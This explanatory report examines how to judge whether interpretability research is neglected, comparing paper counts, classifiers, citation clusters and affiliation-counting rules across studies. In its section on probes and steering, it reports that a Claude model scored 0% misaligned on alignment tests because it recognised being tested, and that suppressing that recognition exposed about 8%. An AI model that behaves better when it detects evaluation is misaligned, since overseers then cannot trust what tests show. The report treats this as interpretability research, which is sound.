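# Measuring whether interpretability research is neglected: papers, grants, researchers and compute by affiliation

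## What it means for an interpretability direction to be neglected

Interpretability is research that aims to explain how a machine-learning model produces its outputs, usually by studying the model's internals. The field exists because developers of modern AI systems design a training process that sets a neural network's numerical parameters, so nobody has written down how the finished network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into three threads. In the first, researchers build models that people can read by design, such as decision trees. In the second, they study why a model made one particular decision, often by estimating how much each part of the input contributed. In the third, mechanistic interpretability, they try to identify the internal computations and representations behind a model's behaviour across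 a whole class of problems.

People often say that a direction in interpretability research is underfunded, and the usual reason they give is that AI companies have little reason to pursue it. This combines several claims, and data on papers, grants, researchers and compute are much more relevant to some than to others.

### Agendas within interpretability

An agenda is a line of research within interpretability with its own question and methods. Four agendas in the mechanistic thread differ in how much they cost, how soon a company could use their results and who can work on them.

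A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They then try to match the features to human concepts. In 2024 a team at Anthropic used the method on a medium-sized language model and found features for unsafe code, deception and power-seeking. The method requires access to the model's internals and enough compute to train the dictionary, and both requirements grow with the model.

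Probes and steering need far fewer resources. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activity. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in that activity to change what the model does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where steering was immediately useful to a company. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

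Other researchers want a full account of how networks work. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for this in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, citing his team's work on circuits, which are small sets of connected components that carry out a task. He concedes that less ambitious approaches can have more immediate value. Google DeepMind's team moved away from seeking a full account during 2025, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for work that researchers can validate on today's models.

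Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. It depends on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these are still hard to obtain. Access limits this agenda as much as money does, because researchers outside companies must either study models whose developers release checkpoints or pay to train their own.

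Several kinds of organisation do this work. Of the 29 people who make up Sharkey and colleagues, five list a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) as their affiliation, nine list a university, and fifteen list nonprofits, start-ups and other research groups.

### The claim about companies

The usual argument for neglect is that companies fund the agendas that improve their products, protect their reputation or help them comply with regulation, so agendas that do none of these things depend on universities, nonprofits and philanthropists, who have less money. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that companies do some less profitable research, but that such work will always struggle to compete internally with projects that make money, so universities should in principle take up the neglected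 questions.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) applied this reasoning to AI safety in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into categories, then considered companies' incentives to pursue each one. They singled out three categories with few or no papers and weak incentives: deliberately built examples of misaligned models, safety in systems of several AIs, and safety by design. They concluded that these may progress slowly without help from government, civil society, philanthropists or academia.

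Mechanistic interpretability is not among the three. It ranked second, with 19 papers (24% of the total), most of them from Anthropic. The study counts it as one category, so the data cannot show whether companies favour one agenda within it over another. A claim that developmental interpretability, for example, suffers from weak company incentives would need evidence about individual agendas.

A company's choice of agenda does not reveal its motive. Google DeepMind's team says it changed course because progress on ambitious reverse-engineering was disappointing and more capable models offered new research opportunities. Gao pursues the ambitious agenda at OpenAI, a competitor, although he says in the comments on *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that he does not speak for its whole interpretability team. A simple model in which every company drops whatever lacks commercial value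 does not fit this split very well.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

An agenda is neglected if it receives few resources, measured in absolute terms or as a share of a stated total. To test this, one adds up the money, working time and compute that the agenda receives from every source, and compares each total with a baseline. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and put 761 of them (34.9%) under interpretability, more than under any other heading. A plausible claim of neglect therefore has to concern a particular agenda within interpretability, and whoever makes it has to specify whether the agenda is small relative to interpretability, AI safety or AI research in general.

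It is a different claim to say that companies supply few of an agenda's resources. Testing it requires a breakdown of the total by funder or employer, and it can be true of an agenda of any size. For example, a government could generously fund an agenda that companies ignore, while an agenda with only four researchers could be staffed entirely by one company. Low company involvement can also reflect a sensible division of labour. Delaney and colleagues suggest that academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models and can easily publish the results.

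An agenda is underfunded if it receives so little that an extra dollar would do more good there than in the alternatives. Totals and breakdowns don't establish this. Relevant evidence would include what recent additional funding produced, whether funders are turning away strong proposals for lack of money, and the same information about competing agendas.

Sparse autoencoders show how far the last claim can differ from the other two. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them, as did many others. The team then tested them on concrete tasks. It expected probes built from sparse-autoencoder features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results on making models unlearn information were similarly poor, though the method did help researchers discover things inside a model that they had not thought to look for. The team cut back its work because the technique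 did not seem useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment". It based this judgement about returns on task results, not on a count of papers or people.

Other researchers may weigh the same results differently. Gao argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to tell what is happening inside a model when rival hypotheses are hard to distinguish. If he is right, funding work on understanding could have benefits that short-term tasks don't measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the allocation of resources among interpretability's research orientations as an open, non-technical problem.

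### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The terms used to discuss neglect come largely from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed a framework for choosing what to fund at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) first set out the framework, which asked of each cause what the problem was, what interventions were possible and who else was working on it. GiveWell wanted causes where philanthropic funding and presence were unusually low relative to the problem's importance and tractability and the opportunities around it.

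A year later Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), named three criteria:

- **Importance:** how much good a success would do.
- **Tractability:** how good the prospects of success are.
- **Crowdedness:** how much of the existing effort already pushes towards the same goals. Later versions turn this round and call it neglectedness.

He warned that a field can be crowded in one respect and neglected in another, such as when it has a lot of academic research but little work by think tanks. Similarly, an interpretability agenda could have many doctoral students but almost no one with access to a frontier model.

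The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned the criteria into quantities in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do, solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling direct effort would solve, and neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars already go to the problem. When defined precisely, the three multiply to give the good that one extra person or dollar does. Resource counts inform only the neglectedness term. For example, counting the people who study sparse autoencoders doesn't measure how much a complete success would be worth, or how much closer twice as many people would bring it.

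*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) explains that Open Philanthropy aimed to move money between causes until the last dollar did equal good in each, and used the three criteria where it could not estimate that directly. Oehlsen calls tractability typically the hardest of the three to assess. This helps explain why arguments about funding rely so heavily on neglectedness, for which there are numbers. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours and its readers give the criterion too much weight with very little justification. Coefficient Giving has moved some way in this direction. According to its *Strategic Cause Selection*, importance carries significantly more weight than it did a decade ago, and a cause need not be neglected to receive money.

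One difficulty in applying the framework to interpretability is deciding whose spending counts. Oehlsen's measure of "relevant" spending typically leaves out private investment, whereas Coefficient Giving's current page lists businesses among those whose attention makes a cause less neglected. Suppose philanthropists spend $1 million a year on an agenda and companies spend $99 million. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where a tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by two points, the agenda scores 10 for neglectedness if only the philanthropic money counts and 6 if all of it does.

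How neglected a problem looks also depends on how it is defined, and any agenda looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. 80,000 Hours cautions that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it.

The reason for the neglect also matters. 80,000 Hours argues that low spending is a good sign only if others are staying away for bad reasons. A philanthropist has an opening if a company ignores an agenda because the benefits would go to the public, but low spending is a bad sign if researchers leave because the methods keep failing.

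### From money to publications

Each kind of data measures a different stage of research. Money pays for researchers' time and for compute, the processing power used to run experiments. Researchers use that time and compute to produce results, some of which are published. Money, people and compute are therefore inputs to research, while results and publications are its outputs.

Grant records track funding, but only money that passes from one organisation to another, so they omit a company's budget for its own interpretability team. Headcounts and compute data track the resources that funding pays for. Headcounts work best in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one unit is one person's full working time or the same amount split among several people. Paper counts track output, and they are often used as a proxy for results because no dataset counts results directly.

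The link between research and publication is the hardest to observe from outside. The publication rate is the fraction of an organisation's or agenda's research effort that ends in public output. For companies, the evidence about this rate is indirect. Publication is also selective at universities, but in a different way. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the interpretability community does not sufficiently reward work for demonstrating practical value. If so, an agenda that mainly yields working tools may produce fewer papers than one that yields new methods, even with the same funding.

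The grants, researchers and compute that go into a research direction can be far out of proportion to the papers that come out. In an invented example, a small company team pursues agenda A, which requires training large models from scratch, while university groups pursue agenda B, which needs only small experiments on models that anyone can download.

| Per year | Agenda A | Agenda B | A's share of the total |
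|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $12 million | $6 million | 67% |
| Spending on compute | $6 million | $1.2 million | 83% |
| Researchers (FTE) | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| Projects finished | 12 | 60 | 17% |
| Papers published | 4 | 60 | 6% |

Agenda A looks badly neglected when measured by papers, but it receives twice as much money as agenda B. Secrecy explains only part of the gap. The company publishes a third of its finished projects, but even if it published all of them, A's share of papers would be only 17%. The rest of the gap comes from cost, since a project in A costs $1 million and a project in B costs $100,000. On the 80,000 Hours scale, agenda A scores about 10 for neglectedness by staff and about 8 by money. When the scores differ, 80,000 Hours advises using the lower one, because that is where most of the resources are.

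## Deciding which papers count as interpretability research

Counting interpretability papers by company or university requires a list of those papers. Researchers have mostly made such lists by searching for keywords, grouping papers that cite one another, or having a language model read titles and abstracts. Each method includes some papers that don't belong and misses some that do. Precision is the share of selected papers that are interpretability research, and recall is the share of all interpretability papers that the method selects.

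### Keyword search

In a keyword search, the researcher keeps every paper in a database whose title, abstract or author-supplied keywords contain a word or phrase from a chosen list. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used a refined version of this method on 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Software extracted key phrases from titles and author-supplied keywords, then merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model". The label "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

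*Unboxing the Black Box* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes two errors in keyword searches. Exclusion means missing a relevant paper because it never uses the search term, and broadness means including papers about mechanisms unrelated to AI models. Khanbayov and Kurban reduced broadness by searching only major AI conferences, but this doesn't reduce exclusion. They note that authors at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, tend to name the task they study, while authors at ICML, a machine-learning conference, tend to name the method. A keyword list based on one community's papers will therefore miss a larger share of the relevant papers in another.

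The search can also exclude papers for reasons unrelated to interpretability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked for safety research only among papers that mentioned terms such as "language model", "transformer" or "GPT". This would usually exclude an interpretability paper about an older kind of image classifier.

A longer list of terms raises recall but lowers precision, so some researchers add a second filter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard off-topic papers. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched keywords from both lists. Counting these 609 papers as safety research would raise the safety total by 21%.

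### The dispute over "mechanistic"

The most obvious search term for much of this research has no settled meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four ways in which researchers use "mechanistic interpretability":

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network that help to explain how it turns inputs into outputs.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
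- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that formed around the term, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about catastrophic risks from AI.
- **Broad cultural:** all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe that reads the grammatical structure of a sentence from a model's internal activity, but does not intervene to check whether the model uses that information. The resulting paper meets the broad technical definition but not the narrow one, which requires causal evidence. It may or may not meet the narrow cultural definition, depending on who wrote it.

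Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the history of the field. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. This approach was new in computer vision, but when researchers in Olah's tradition turned to language models in 2021, others had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks since 2016. The older community had a popular workshop from 2018 and its own track at ACL from 2020. The newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023, and some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would advance dangerous capabilities.

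Counting conference papers from before mid-2023 misses much of the newer community's work, and searching for "mechanistic" misses much of the older community's. Even insiders applied the label inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that an influential guide by Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not give that label to the paper he credited for the technique.

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability and that students were keen to work on it, which gave the older community reasons to adopt the label. Some of the growth from 13 papers to 100 may therefore be relabelling rather than new research. One could test this by checking how many of the 2025 authors had already published similar work under another label.

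Later papers draw the boundary in different places. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a strict definition that requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. It excludes concept-based interpretability, which explains models through concepts that people already use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a literature review, selects work by method. It includes work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering, and excludes explanations that come only from changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs.

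### Citation clusters

Papers on the same subject tend to cite one another whatever words they use. Software can use these links to sort the literature into clusters, and a researcher can then pick out the relevant ones. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, did this at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation. They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning in four steps:

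1. They wrote keywords for each area. Those for interpretability were "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab".
2. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI. This left 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and dropped the clusters that were mainly about other topics, which left 13.
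4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster to estimate how many of its papers were relevant. They discarded clusters below 40%, which left eight.

Two of the eight concerned interpretability. The larger contained 3,521 papers on techniques for making machine-learning models easier to interpret, and Toner and Acharya judged about 86% of them relevant. The other contained 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks, of which they judged about 79% relevant. Together that makes about 4,200 relevant papers. Each share has a margin of error of ten percentage points, so the total could be as low as 3,700 or as high as 4,700 if both shares were off by that much in the same direction.

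The method found papers that a keyword search would have missed, but it accepted or rejected whole clusters. Toner and Acharya discarded five candidate clusters for interpretability in which between 12% and 28% of papers seemed relevant. Applying those percentages to the clusters' sizes suggests that about 530 relevant papers were lost. One of the five consisted mainly of 548 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Some of those papers only tried to improve performance, while others studied how neural networks represent language, and Toner and Acharya found it hard to separate relevant from irrelevant work. They estimated that 16% was relevant and called the figure especially tentative. The relevant papers lost this way probably aren't a random sample of interpretability research, because how networks represent language was a central subject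 for the older community that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

Clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. CSET updated its map in August 2021, so the clusters Toner and Acharya used no longer existed in their original form by the time they published. They listed the closest match for each, but a later researcher cannot measure growth just by looking up the same clusters. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most work on large language models.

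Grouping papers by the similarity of their text can also hide a research agenda if the clusters are too coarse. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used this method and found five clusters, none of which was interpretability. Their labels included "agent alignment" and "tool alignment", so interpretability papers must have been spread among broader groups.

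They also found a false fall in preprints after 2020, because they had collected papers from existing reading lists, many of which nobody had updated since then. When they trained a classifier and searched more widely, they found that preprints had risen rapidly. This kind of error would be easy to mistake for growing neglect.

### Classifiers and language models

A classifier can apply a written definition to far more papers than people could read. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) developed one with CSET staff. ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. Safety must be a paper's main subject. The definition covers explainability, robustness, alignment and undesired bias, but usually excludes research agendas and most work on privacy.

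CSET staff labelled articles by hand using this definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. It used the rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on that set. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of AI research. ETO deliberately made the definition broad and says its numbers are estimates.

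A general-purpose language model can skip the training and follow written instructions directly. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in July 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

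- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety and assigned each to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest subject with 657 papers, ahead of alignment training with 457. It made up 28% of the safety papers but only 1.2% of all accepted papers.

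The tracker's instructions place explainable AI outside safety, though many researchers would draw the boundary elsewhere. Explainable AI usually means methods for explaining a model's decisions to the people who use it or are affected by it. It overlaps heavily with interpretability, and some authors use the terms interchangeably. Two papers with similar methods can therefore end up in different classes if one abstract mentions misalignment and the other mentions trust in medical software. The tracker's makers acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy and have published the classifying model's reasoning for each safety paper.

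A language model's answers about a paper are easier to check when they concern what the authors claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, used a language model to record whether papers claim to propose a new method or to run a study with human users, but not to judge their scientific merit. Whether a paper counts as interpretability research is harder to check, because the answer depends on a definition that the paper's authors may not share.

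### Why the totals differ

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) relies partly on how conferences classify papers. ACL and EMNLP, both language-processing conferences, have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, and the study collected 477 papers from it. The number per year rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout. The paper's definition of interpretability research is broad and includes work on models' limitations and robustness as well as their internals.

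| Source | Method | Literature searched | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters | Scholarly literature in general | To 2021 | About 4,200 |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Language model | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 657 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Conference track | ACL, EMNLP | 2020–2023 | 477 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Keyword "mechanistic interpretability" | Five AI conferences | 2023–2025 | 140 |

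Comparing the first two rows directly would misleadingly suggest that interpretability research shrank by more than four-fifths while AI research grew rapidly. The difference in period makes the gap harder to explain, because Toner and Acharya's clusters date from before August 2021 and the tracker found only 66 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2021.

Venue and definition explain the difference better. The CSET map draws on journals, conferences and preprints from many databases, while the tracker covers three selective conferences and leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Toner and Acharya also searched for explainability by name, whereas the tracker puts it in another category. CSET could count a journal article on explaining a medical classifier's decisions, but the tracker would exclude it because of both its venue and its topic.

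The number of papers counted depends heavily on which venues are included, as the language conferences show. The tracker includes 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, across all subjects. Over the same period, ACL and EMNLP, which it does not cover, accepted more than twice as many papers in their interpretability and analysis track alone. Many of those papers would not meet the tracker's definition of safety, but anyone who used the tracker to argue that interpretability was neglected in those years would overlook a large research community.

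A broad definition can shift totals just as far in the other direction. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, about five times the tracker's worldwide total. *Whose Safety?*, which also used a language model to classify papers, has a narrower safety class than an earlier study of overlapping venues, which included robustness and explainability. *Whose Safety?* concludes that the scope of safety is a matter of definition. A claim of neglect should therefore come with its definition and list of venues, and it is more convincing if it still holds when either changes.

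### Testing a classifier by hand

To measure precision and recall, people label a sample of papers and compare their labels with the classifier's. They should work from a written definition without seeing the classifier's answers. It helps if two people label each paper, because frequent disagreement means the definition is unclear.

This example uses the tracker's totals with invented test results. The classifier selected 657 papers as interpretability research and rejected 55,137. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the selected papers and agree that 170 are interpretability research. Precision is 170/200, or 85%, so about 558 of the 657 belong. The reviewers then read 1,000 randomly chosen rejected papers and find five that the classifier should have selected. If the same rate holds for all the rejected papers, it missed about 276. The true total would be about 558 + 276 = 834, and recall would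 be 558/834, or 67%.

The recall estimate is much weaker than the precision estimate because it depends on five papers. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed papers is about 120 to 640, which puts recall between 47% and 83%. Reviewers can narrow this range by reading more of the papers that were likely rejected by mistake, such as those in the tracker's explainable AI class, and weighting each class by its size.

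Many tests do not properly check the rejected papers. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) combined keywords, a language model and manual checks, but did not check papers on which all three sources of labels agreed. It acknowledges that papers missed by all three may remain undetected. *Whose Safety?* used human reviewers where two language models disagreed, and the reviewers agreed with the study's labels in 96 of 131 cases (73%). This helps with difficult papers but does not catch mistakes that both models made.

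In a test by Mosbach and colleagues, a classifier missed more than half of the interpretability papers. They had trained it to identify such papers outside the conference tracks, and they compared its results with their own labels for 556 papers. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 42%. It classified 488 papers correctly, which is consistent with it finding 50 interpretability papers and missing 68. It would be wrong to apply this recall to their whole collection of 185,384 papers, because 456 of the 556 drew heavily on interpretability findings, and such papers are likely to be especially hard to classify.

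A search with low recall is acceptable when the goal is to show that interpretability research has influence, because undercounting papers makes the estimate conservative. But undercounting biases the results towards a finding of neglect, since every missed paper makes the field look smaller.

### Counting papers in one agenda

All of these problems get worse when counting the papers in a single agenda, because a few mistakes hardly affect a total of 657 but can double a total of ten. Suppose a classifier sorts the tracker's 657 interpretability papers into agendas, finding 80% of the papers that belong to an agenda and wrongly adding 2% of those that don't. For an agenda with ten papers, it would find eight and wrongly add about 13, giving a total of 21.

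| | Large agenda | Small agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that belong | 300 | 20 |
| Papers correctly found | 240 | 16 |
| Papers wrongly added | 7 | 13 |
| Reported total | 247 | 29 |
| Precision | 97% | 55% |

The same classifier understates the large agenda by 18% and overstates the small one by 45%. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier handles a rare category. In a real example, *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to label passages in companies' annual reports. Recall was between 91% and 97% for its main labels, but all 40 passages the model tagged as describing actual harm were false positives, because the test set contained no true cases.

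New agendas also lack a settled vocabulary. A search for "developmental interpretability" would miss earlier research on how structure forms during training. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite one example, a 2020 paper on the "embryology" of a language model. They also note that language researchers were interested in sparse encoding long before sparse autoencoders became popular. Counting only papers that use an agenda's new name makes the agenda look smaller and younger than it is.

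Some papers fit two agendas equally well. The tracker gives each safety paper a single subject, so a paper on a probe that detects deception could go under interpretability, monitoring (53 papers) or scheming and deception (34 papers). *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a hand-compiled review of AI safety research in 2025, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on extracting latent knowledge (what a model represents internally as true even when its output is false). Moving two papers from the deception group to the latent knowledge group would reverse which is larger. By the review's own account, the section "isn't very conceptually clean".

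Allowing several labels per paper shows such overlaps, though the agendas' shares will then add up to more than 100%. For an agenda with a few dozen candidate papers, reading them all and publishing the list is also practical, and lets researchers who work on the agenda point out missing papers.

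## Counting papers by company and university affiliation

To measure companies' share of interpretability papers, a researcher must decide which organisations get credit for each paper, based on the authors' affiliations (the organisations they name on the paper). This is easy when all the authors name the same organisation. But papers often have authors from several organisations, and the measured share then depends on how the researcher divides the credit.

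### Four attribution rules

Existing counts use four main rules:

- **First author:** the whole paper goes to the organisation of the author listed first, who in machine learning has usually done most of the hands-on work.
- **Any author:** every organisation named on the paper gets credit for one whole paper. This is also called full counting.
- **Fractional:** each organisation gets a share of the paper equal to its share of the authors.
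- **Lead organisation:** someone judges which organisation led the work, and that organisation gets the whole paper.

A hypothetical paper on probes has five authors. The first is a doctoral student who did the work during a fellowship at a nonprofit, and she lists her university first and the nonprofit second. The second is another student at the same university. The third and fourth work for a company, and one of them mentored the fellow. The last is a professor at the university who also works part-time for the company, and he lists both.

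Under a first-author count, the paper goes to the university. Under an any-author count, the university, the nonprofit and the company each get one paper. Under a fractional count that splits each person with two affiliations equally between them, the company has 2.5 of the five authors, the university has 2 and the nonprofit has 0.5. Under a lead-organisation count, the whole paper could go to the nonprofit, because it hosted the fellowship.

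| Rule | University | Nonprofit | Company | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any author | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lead organisation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right counting rule depends on the claim. Counting papers with any company author shows how often company researchers take part in an agenda, while counting by first author or lead organisation is better for finding out who drives it. Fractional counting comes closest to dividing up the labour, so it best suits claims about resources. But it gives a co-author who commented on a draft the same credit as one who spent a year on the experiments, and it gives a company no credit for any compute it lent. None of these rules shows who paid a fellow listed as an author.

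A percentage based on any-author counts also depends on whether the denominator is papers or credits. The company in the example appears on 100% of the papers but holds a third of the credits.

### Authors with several employers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares the output of five companies and six universities. It assigns each author only one affiliation. If an author lists one of these eleven institutions, it uses that one. Otherwise, it uses the first affiliation listed in the database.

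This favours the institutions on the list. If the list contained the company from the invented paper but not the university, the professor would count entirely as a company author and the company's share would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If it contained the university but not the company, he would count entirely as an academic and the company's share would fall to 0.4. A nonprofit that isn't on the list gets no credit for authors who also name an institution that is.

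Fellowships are a larger problem in interpretability because much of the field's training happens outside universities. In programmes such as MATS, new researchers work with established mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. The fellow typically does most of the work, the mentor supplies ideas and supervision, and the programme hosts the project. The AI Safety Research Tracker, the dataset of conference papers described in the previous section, credits papers from these projects to the fellowship programme, even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements. It applies the same rule to Anthropic Fellows, which Anthropic runs. A count that treats that programme as a separate organisation will understate Anthropic's involvement.

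People also change jobs between doing the work and publishing it. A student might finish her experiments in March, join a company in June and have the paper accepted by a conference in September. She might list her old university, her new employer or both. The preprint and the conference version can also list different affiliations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* merges the two versions and generally keeps the peer-reviewed one, so a new employer can receive credit for work that a university supported. According to the paper, academic experts constantly move between academia and corporate labs.

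Google merged its research group Google Brain into DeepMind in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues exclude Google Brain papers from before the merger but include papers from the merged company, so they could leave out a team's work in 2022 and count the same team's work in 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* combines everything labelled "Google" or "DeepMind" under the name Google DeepMind, so that name covers different sets of people in the two studies.

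### Anthropic's share of the labs' papers

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a count of safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They included a paper if one of the companies had published it on its website or if the first author listed one of them as an affiliation. Under this rule, the invented paper on probes would count as a company paper only if the company put it on its website.

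They read the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search for preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They put each paper in the category that fit best. A preprint with a university student as first author and two co-authors from OpenAI would not count unless OpenAI also published it.

The first version of the study counted 61 papers, 17 of them (28%) on mechanistic interpretability. The researchers then found that an error in their code had dropped papers. The totals given earlier, 80 and 19, come from the corrected version.

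| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 61 | 80 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 (28%) | 19 (24%) |
| From Anthropic | 12 | 12 to 14 |
| From Google DeepMind and OpenAI together | 5 | 5 to 7 |

Interpretability's share fell even though its count rose, because 17 of the 19 recovered papers were on other subjects. If the correction only added papers, the first version had missed 11% of the interpretability papers and 28% of the rest. A search that misses papers can therefore make a subject look better supported than it is, if it misses a larger proportion of the papers on other subjects. The researchers have withdrawn their original figure of 28% for interpretability's share.

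The table gives ranges because the corrected version counts 19 papers, but its text still has the original figure for Anthropic, "12 out of the 17 papers". Anthropic produced between 63% and 74% of the 19, depending on who wrote the two extra papers.

About two-thirds or more of the labs' papers on mechanistic interpretability came from Anthropic. Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published between five and seven in 31 months, or about one every four to six months. It would therefore be misleading to conclude from these papers that AI companies in general invest heavily in this research. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the concentration may reflect Anthropic's values and history rather than the incentives that all companies face.

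The data end in July 2024, before Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course in 2025, so they are not a reliable guide to how the three companies divide the work today.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* adds universities to the comparison. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. The version published in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026 has the same totals and period.

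The paper uses fractional counting for most of its analysis. If two of a publication's four authors are from OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the publication and half its citations. Author order does not affect the credit. The paper also reports unadjusted totals, so readers can see how much fractional counting changes the results.

| Safety and reliability papers | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
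|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Fractional | 438 | 255 | 37% |

Fractional counting raises the companies' share, because the universities lose 45% of their total and the companies lose 33%. This suggests that university researchers share more of their papers with people outside the eleven institutions. The unadjusted counts for the two groups add up to exactly 1,178, so any paper with authors from both groups must either appear in only one group's count or count twice in the total.

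The main source of data for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, the company with the most interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' study. To fill the gap, the study adds papers collected from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, some of them taken from Delaney and colleagues' dataset. The two studies are therefore not independent sources on those companies, and an omission in Delaney and colleagues' dataset could carry over to *Real-World Gaps*.

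This repair also means that work from Anthropic and OpenAI is counted differently from work by other institutions. Everything they published as research on their websites counts as generative AI research, including blog posts that don't duplicate a paper. For other institutions, a paper had to be in OpenAlex and match the keyword search described earlier. An interpretability post about a small image model could therefore count for Anthropic, while a similar paper from Berkeley might not.

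Meta had neither advantage, because nobody collected papers from its website. It has 64 fractional papers on generative AI, the same as OpenAI and about a sixth of Microsoft's 369. According to the paper, these counts probably understate the companies' impact.

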